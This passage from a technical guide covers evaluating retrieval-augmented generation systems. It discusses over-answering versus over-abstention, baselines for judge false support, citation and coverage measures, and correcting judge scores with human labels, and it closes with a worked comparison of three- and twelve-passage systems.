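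A model should answer when given the sufficient context and refuse when given the insufficient one. Answering when it should refuse is called over-answering, and refusing when it should answer is called over-abstention. The strictest score counts a pair only if the model answers correctly with the first context and refuses with the second. Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models, and over-answering was clearly the more common error for 35 of them. The table gives four examples, with scores averaged over the benchmark's four subsets.

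| Model | Correct with sufficient context | Refused with insufficient context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 78.4% | 82.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, without reasoning | 78.5% | 72.2% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, with reasoning | 81.4% | 43.4% | 33.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9% | 87.8% | 32.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning had the highest accuracy of all 39 models when the context was sufficient. A test that always supplied the evidence would have ranked it first, even though it answered more than half of the questions for which the evidence was missing. Olmo-3-7B had the opposite problem, refusing too often, and scored almost the same on pairs.

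Zhang and colleagues also counted the correct answers that models gave with the insufficient context, which they call internal knowledge leakage. All the models gave some, and in most model families the larger models gave more. Memory is the obvious source, but some of the "insufficient" contexts may also have been sufficient. Min and colleagues found that one paragraph was enough to answer about a third of HotpotQA's chain questions, so replacing the other paragraph would not always make the question unanswerable. Consistent with this, Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning over-answered on 79% of the pairs with a swapped passage and on 45% to 54% of those in the other subsets.

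In one subset, the passages contain invented facts that conflict with the real ones, so a model that answers from memory gets the questions wrong. This makes memory easier to rule out as the source of a correct answer. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning answered 89.6% of these questions correctly when given the true passages and 54.2% when given the altered ones, so it evidently did not always follow the text.

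Both studies tested the model that writes the answer, but a developer could use the same pairs to test a judge. The judge would check the same answer once against the sufficient context and once against the insufficient one. The two contexts are nearly the same length and on the same topic, but only one is meant to support the answer, so a reliable judge should change its verdict from yes to no. If the verdict stays yes, either the rewritten context still supports it or the judge has accepted an unsupported answer.

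### Judge answers against another question's context

False support is easiest to measure when the context should contain no support. A developer replaces each answer's context with one that the system retrieved for a different question, matched for number of passages and approximate length. The judge still receives the original question and answer. Nearly every yes verdict is then a mistake, so the share of yes verdicts is a baseline for false support. Repeating this at each value of k shows whether the baseline rises with context size.

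The baseline can then correct the scores from the crossed test. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of claims with an unrelated small context and 8% with an unrelated large one. Rearranging the earlier formula for false support, which assumes that the judge never misses real support, gives the true share S from the observed score F and the baseline f:

S = (F − f) / (1 − f).

For the answers written from the small context, the score of 0.55 becomes 0.53/0.98 = 0.54, and the score of 0.68 becomes 0.60/0.92 = 0.65. The rise shrinks from 0.13 to 0.11, so false support would account for about 0.02 of the original rise.

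That is probably an underestimate, because passages about another question are easier to dismiss than the near misses that a real search returns. A harder test would use passages retrieved for the same question, with everything that supports the answer removed. PFaithBench's rewritten contexts are close to this. But harder contexts are more likely to retain some real support, so a human should read a sample of the yes verdicts.

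Randomly chosen contexts can contain real support if the collection covers one narrow subject. For example, two questions about the same circuit breaker may need the same page. General claims cause a similar problem because many passages support them. If a tool scores non-contradiction, the baseline would be close to 1, and the developer could at least infer from this which definition the tool uses.

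Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *RECOM*, used random pairings to check measures of a different kind of answer. They collected questions from r/AskReddit, a forum where people mostly ask for opinions and stories, and had five small open models answer them in under 50 words. They compared each answer with the replies people had posted. For the baseline, they shuffled the answers so that every question was paired with an answer to another question. Both sets contained the same texts, so differences in length or style could not explain a gap between them.

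Three judge models rated answers to 1,000 of the questions under both conditions. Faithfulness, scored from 1 to 5, measured how well each answer reflected the views in up to 50 of the replies.

| Judge | Real answers | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 3.20 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.18 | 1.17 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 2.85 | 1.18 |

The judges gave the shuffled answers close to the lowest possible rating. BERTScore, an older automatic measure that compares texts word by word using embeddings, was much worse at telling them apart from the real answers. Its F1 was 85% to 87% for the real answers and averaged 84% for the shuffled ones.

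A measure with a low baseline can still be poor at ranking systems. The three judges easily separated real from shuffled answers but gave the five models only slightly different scores, perhaps because the models were similar in quality. The judges also agreed closely with one another, but half of the items used to measure agreement were shuffled answers, which are easy to agree on.

Krishnappa and colleagues' baseline was probably lower because their setting differs from retrieval-augmented generation. Their models answered without retrieved passages, and the replies were opinions, not evidence for factual claims. More importantly, they shuffled the answers and kept each question with its replies, so a judge could reject a shuffled answer for being plainly off-topic, without checking it against the replies. The test for retrieval-augmented systems shuffles the contexts and keeps each answer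 with its question. The answer then looks reasonable and may well be true, so the judge can reject it only by detecting that the passages do not support it.

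## What to measure and report alongside faithfulness

The crossed and mismatched-context tests can explain why a faithfulness score changed. For routine comparisons, a developer also needs measures that do not rise just because the judge has more text to search. Citation measures avoid this by checking each claim against one passage. Coverage measures count how many of the facts the answer should contain actually appear in it. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels helps the developer decide how far to trust the judge.

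### Support from a particular passage

Es and colleagues check each claim against the whole context, so a claim passes if any passage supports it. Citation measures check each claim against the passage the answer cites for it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. If gold passages are available, a developer can also compute the share of supported claims whose support comes from a gold passage.

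Suppose a system answers the question about Einstein's birth from ten passages, of which the first and fourth are gold. Its answer makes four claims:

| Claim | Passage cited | Does it support the claim? | Where the support is |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born on 14 March 1879 | 1 | Yes | 1 (gold) |
| He was born in Ulm | 6, on his father's business there | No | 4 (gold) |
| The family moved to Munich in 1880 | 7 | Yes | 7 |
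| His father was a salesman | None | – | 9 |

Faithfulness is 4/4, or 1.00, because the context supports every claim. Citation precision is 2/3, while citation recall and the gold-supported share are both 2/4. If the judge had only the top four passages, faithfulness would fall to 0.50, because the support for the last two claims is in passages 7 and 9.

The measures detect different problems. The claim about Ulm is true and the context supports it, but a reader who follows the citation will find only the father's business. The claims about Munich and the father are sound but don't help answer the question. A low gold-supported share can also mean that annotators missed a useful passage, so it is a reason to read some of the claims before concluding that the search failed.

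The TREC evaluations score both citation precision and citation recall by counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. A sentence without a citation lowers recall but leaves precision unchanged. Thakur and colleagues report that one system in the 2024 evaluation scored 0.698 for precision and 0.445 for recall. Assessors judged only the first citation in each sentence, so the ratio of the two scores implies that roughly a third of the system's sentences had no citation.

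### How well automatic checks agree with people

All these measures require a person or a program to judge whether a passage supports a statement. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven automatic metrics from before language model judges became common. The test used 12,681 pairs of statements and citations from AI search engines, which people had labelled as full, partial or no support.

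The best metric overall was AutoAIS, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether one text implies another. It scored fully supported statements above unsupported ones 93% of the time (guessing would give 50%), fully supported above partially supported ones 82% of the time, and partially supported above unsupported ones 74% of the time. But two simpler measures of text similarity did better than AutoAIS at picking out supporting text from a pool with many irrelevant chunks. A metric that does well on single pairs may therefore do less well when it has more text to search.

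GPT-4o had similar trouble in the 2024 TREC evaluation, where it gave the same label as the human assessor for 56% of the pairs that people judged without seeing its label. Agreement was 74% where the human found full support, 49% for partial support and 39% for none. When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, overall agreement rose to 72%, though some of that rise may come from people deferring to the model. Human and GPT-4o rankings of whole systems agreed more closely, with a rank correlation above 0.79.

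Newer judges agree closely with each other, which can be misleading because they may agree much less with humans. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items from AttributionBench, a collection of statements with sources and human labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and the humans. On short factual questions, the models matched 93% and 88% of the human labels. On ExpertQA, which has questions from specialists, they matched 58% and 63%. Each source contributed only 40 items, so these percentages are rough.

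Some of the disagreement may be human error, as it was in the TREC data, but adding more judges cannot settle who is right. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a vote among judges who apply different thresholds is still not tied to the truth, and recommends basing the measure on gold evidence.

### Coverage of required facts

An answer can have perfect citations and still leave out most of what the user needed. To measure coverage, evaluators list the required facts, often called nuggets, before grading. They then count how many of these facts appear in the context and how many appear in the answer.

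Suppose a question requires ten facts. A small context contains six of them and the answer includes five. A large context contains nine and the answer includes six. Faithfulness could be 1.00 in both cases, even though the model used 83% of the required facts in its context the first time and 67% the second.

Coverage counts each fact once, so duplicates do not raise it. But like recall, coverage of the context cannot fall as k grows, so it needs to be reported with the size of the context. Coverage of the answer can fall if the extra text distracts the model.

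The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* describes AutoNuggetizer, a system in which several language models propose facts from relevant documents and one of them, GPT-4.1, merges the lists. The system also marks each fact as vital or useful. In two of the three grading procedures, human assessors then edit the list. The main score is the share of vital facts that the answer states in full. In an example about the social impact of sport, the sample answer states one of the three listed vital facts in full and two partly, so it would score 1/3 on them.

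According to *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025), RAGChecker takes its required facts from a reference answer. Its recall is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the system's answer, and its precision is the share of the system's claims that appear in the reference. It also computes faithfulness against the retrieved chunks. Muhamed points out that the method needs many checks and that mistakes in extracting claims can affect the scores.

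A list of required facts can also include some that the collection does not contain. *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "What is HP?", where HP could mean Hewlett-Packard, horsepower or Harry Potter. A company's documents may never mention Harry Potter, so the paper's recall measure counts only the interpretations that the collection can support. This avoids penalizing the system for facts it could not retrieve, but a user who wanted one of those facts still doesn't get it.

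### Whether better retrieval predicts better coverage

Checking coverage in every answer takes a lot of work, so it would be useful to predict it from the search results alone. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible, using 15 search configurations and four systems for writing answers. They used two sets of tasks: NeuCLIR24, which involves writing reports on 19 complex topics from news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian, and RAG24, which has 55 shorter questions about web pages.

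Each search received two scores. The relevance score gives credit for documents that assessors marked as relevant. The coverage score gives credit for documents that contain required facts, with less credit for facts that a higher-ranked document already contained. The table shows how each score correlated with the coverage of the finished reports on NeuCLIR24.

| Answering system | Relevance score, by topic | Coverage score, by topic | Coverage score, averaged by search |
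|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Relevance predicted almost nothing about the reports, because several relevant documents can repeat the same fact. Coverage was a better predictor, but only a moderate one for individual topics. The gap was smaller on the shorter web questions, where one good document is often enough. Correlations by topic for those questions were 0.29 to 0.35 for relevance and 0.32 to 0.44 for coverage.

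The last column has only 15 points per system, so a correlation below about 0.51 could be due to chance. Only the simplest system has a higher correlation. Samuel and colleagues explain that a system that writes its own queries and searches again can make up for a weak search engine. In another test, on articles written from videos, reranking raised the share of required facts in the top ten results for all five search methods, but the share in the articles fell slightly for four of them.

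The study also used Llama-70B to write the text answers and, for the web questions, to label which documents contained which facts. All the text systems could process up to 50 documents, so the study does not show what happens when k changes. The results support using coverage to shortlist search engines for a simple system, but the final comparison should include the answers.

### Combining judgments of retrieval and answer

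Averages reported separately can hide how a system behaves when its search fails. von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, combine three yes-or-no judgments for each question:

- R: the context contains all the evidence needed, which is sufficiency.
- A: the model refused to answer.
- T: the answer is correct.

Their probability model follows the order of events in the system: P(R, A, T) = P(R) × P(A | R) × P(T | A, R). The middle term is the chance of a refusal given whether the search succeeded. A fourth variable, G, records whether the language model behaved as intended, by refusing when evidence was missing or answering correctly when it was complete.

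The experiments tested three small open models on three datasets, always with five passages. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries that each need one passage. The embedding search found that passage for 34.7% of the questions.

| | Apertus 8B | Gemma3 12B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 0.239 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| Refused when evidence was missing | 0.039 | 0.382 | 0.513 |
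| Refused when evidence was present | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.060 |
| Correct when it answered without the evidence | 0.161 | 0.192 | 0.256 |
| Correct when it answered with the evidence | 0.402 | 0.485 | 0.494 |
| Behaved as intended (G) | 0.164 | 0.414 | 0.496 |

The three models are almost equally accurate, but Apertus nearly always answers, even without the evidence. For Qwen, justified refusals contribute 0.653 × 0.513 = 0.335 to G, and correct answers with the evidence contribute 0.347 × 0.940 × 0.494 = 0.161, for a total of 0.496.

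G can be too strict on questions that nominally need two passages. On HotpotQA, with search that combined keywords and embeddings, 59% of Qwen's correct answers came from contexts that lacked at least one gold passage. G counts all of these as failures. But Min and colleagues found that one passage is sometimes enough, so some of those answers were probably well supported. Von Däniken and colleagues acknowledge that other policies, such as allowing partial answers, could be reasonable.

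Their analysis also helps decide what people should label. Software can often detect refusals, and R and A together determine G in three of the four possible cases. Only an answer given with complete evidence also needs a check for correctness. For Qwen on HotpotQA, labelling R alone provided 66% of the information about G that labelling both R and T would, compared with 29% for labelling T alone. A team that wants to measure intended behaviour but has little time for labelling should therefore start by labelling whether the context was sufficient.

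### Correcting the judge with human labels

ARES corrects its judges' averages with a method called prediction-powered inference. People label a small sample of answers, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one. The difference between the human and judge averages on the small sample estimates the judge's bias, which is then removed from its average on the large sample:

corrected score = J + (H − J′)

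Here J is the judge's average on N unlabelled answers, and H and J′ are the human and judge averages on the n labelled ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe this correction in words. For a simple average like this one, the 95% confidence interval is

± 1.96 × √(v₁/N + v₂/n),

where v₁ is the variance of the judge's verdicts and v₂ is the variance of the human verdict minus the judge's.

Suppose the judge calls 78% of 2,000 unlabelled answers faithful. On 200 labelled answers, the verdicts are as follows:

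| | Judge: faithful | Judge: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Human: faithful | 136 | 8 |
| Human: unfaithful | 24 | 32 |

The human average is 144/200 = 0.72 and the judge's is 160/200 = 0.80, so the judge's scores average 0.08 too high. The corrected score is 0.78 − 0.08 = 0.70. The two verdicts differ on 16% of the answers, so v₂ = 0.16 − 0.08² = 0.154, and v₁ = 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. The interval is ±0.057.

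The 200 human labels alone would have given 0.72 ± 0.062, so the 2,000 extra verdicts added very little precision. A better judge, one that disagreed with the humans on only ten of the 200 answers and was too generous on eight of those, would have narrowed the interval to ±0.036. Von Däniken and colleagues found much the same with their own correction method. Adding 5,000 verdicts from gpt-4o-mini to 200 human-labelled examples reduced the total width of the interval for G only from 0.094 to 0.080.

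When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES on real systems, its intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance. They tried between 25 and 400 human labels and concluded that ARES needs at least 150. GPT-4 labels worked less well than human ones.

#### Why the labels must include every context size

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on labelled and unlabelled answers. This is doubtful when their contexts differ in size, because the judge that Kumar and colleagues tested missed more errors when they added irrelevant documents.

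Suppose two systems are both faithful in 70% of their answers, but the judge overrates faithfulness more when the context is longer. It gives 0.73 to the system with three passages and 0.78 to the one with twelve. If all the labels come from the three-passage system, the correction is −0.03 for both, and the scores become 0.70 and 0.75. If the developer pools equal numbers of labels from both systems, the correction is −0.055, and the scores become 0.675 and 0.725. Either way, the twelve-passage system still wrongly appears better by 0.05, because subtracting the same number from both scores doesn't change the difference.

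The labelled sample therefore needs answers from each context size, and the developer has to compute a separate correction for each size. With 150 labels per size, comparing two sizes takes 300 labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues instead used one labelled set to rank several systems with ARES, which was less risky in their tests because every context was a single passage.

### A report for two systems

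Suppose a developer compares two systems that differ only in k. Both answer the same 500 questions, each of which has two gold passages. People also label 150 answers from each system, on separate questions, and check one citation in each answer. Faithfulness is one verdict per answer, and refusals do not count towards it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Three passages | Twelve passages |
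|---|---|---|
| Average context (tokens) | 450 | 1,800 |
| Retrieval precision | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± <0.01 |
| Retrieval recall | 0.66 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| Sufficient contexts | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.04 |
| Refusals | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.10 ± 0.03 |
| Faithfulness among answers, judge only | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.03 |
| Faithfulness among answers, corrected | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 0.74 ± 0.07 |
| Citation precision | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.08 |
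| Supported answers with all support in gold passages | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 0.81 ± 0.07 |
| Correct, all questions | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.04 |

The judge's faithfulness scores are 0.10 higher with twelve passages than with three. Compared with the labels, the scores are too high by 0.04 with three passages and by 0.10 with twelve. Correcting for this reduces the difference to 0.04 ± 0.10, which is too uncertain to tell whether either system is more faithful.

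The larger context contained sufficient evidence for 110 more questions, and the system gave 50 more correct answers (330 compared with 280). Precision fell from 0.44 to 0.14, but most of that drop was unavoidable because, with two gold passages per question, precision at k = 12 could not have exceeded 0.17.

Refusals fell from 120 to 50, and on net the system gave 50 more correct answers and 20 more wrong ones. The larger context made the system answer more often, but accuracy among the answers given stayed at about 73% to 74%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal.

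With twelve passages instead of three, the model more often cited a passage that did not support its statement. The share of such citations rose from about one in five to about one in three, a difference of 0.14 ± 0.10.

Low precision is acceptable if questions often need several passages, the sources are trustworthy, and the answering model handles irrelevant text well. An internal assistant that searches a company's approved manuals could reasonably use the twelve-passage system, since missing evidence is its main problem and the extra 1,350 tokens per question may cost little.

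At a million questions a month, the same difference adds 1.35 billion tokens, and a better search at k = 3 or k = 5 may be cheaper. Low precision is also riskier when the collection contains misleading documents, as in Zeng and colleagues' study of political claims. Faithfulness scores might not reflect the harm, so the developer would need to check correctness on the affected questions.

Lawyers, doctors and others who have to check the sources need good citations more than a small context. They can ignore the ten irrelevant passages if the answer points them to the two that matter. The twelve-passage system is a poor choice for them because one in three of its citations fails, even though it answers more questions correctly. The developer could keep k at twelve and add a step that verifies each citation before the answer reaches the reader, then repeat the comparison to see whether the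 system still answers more questions correctly.
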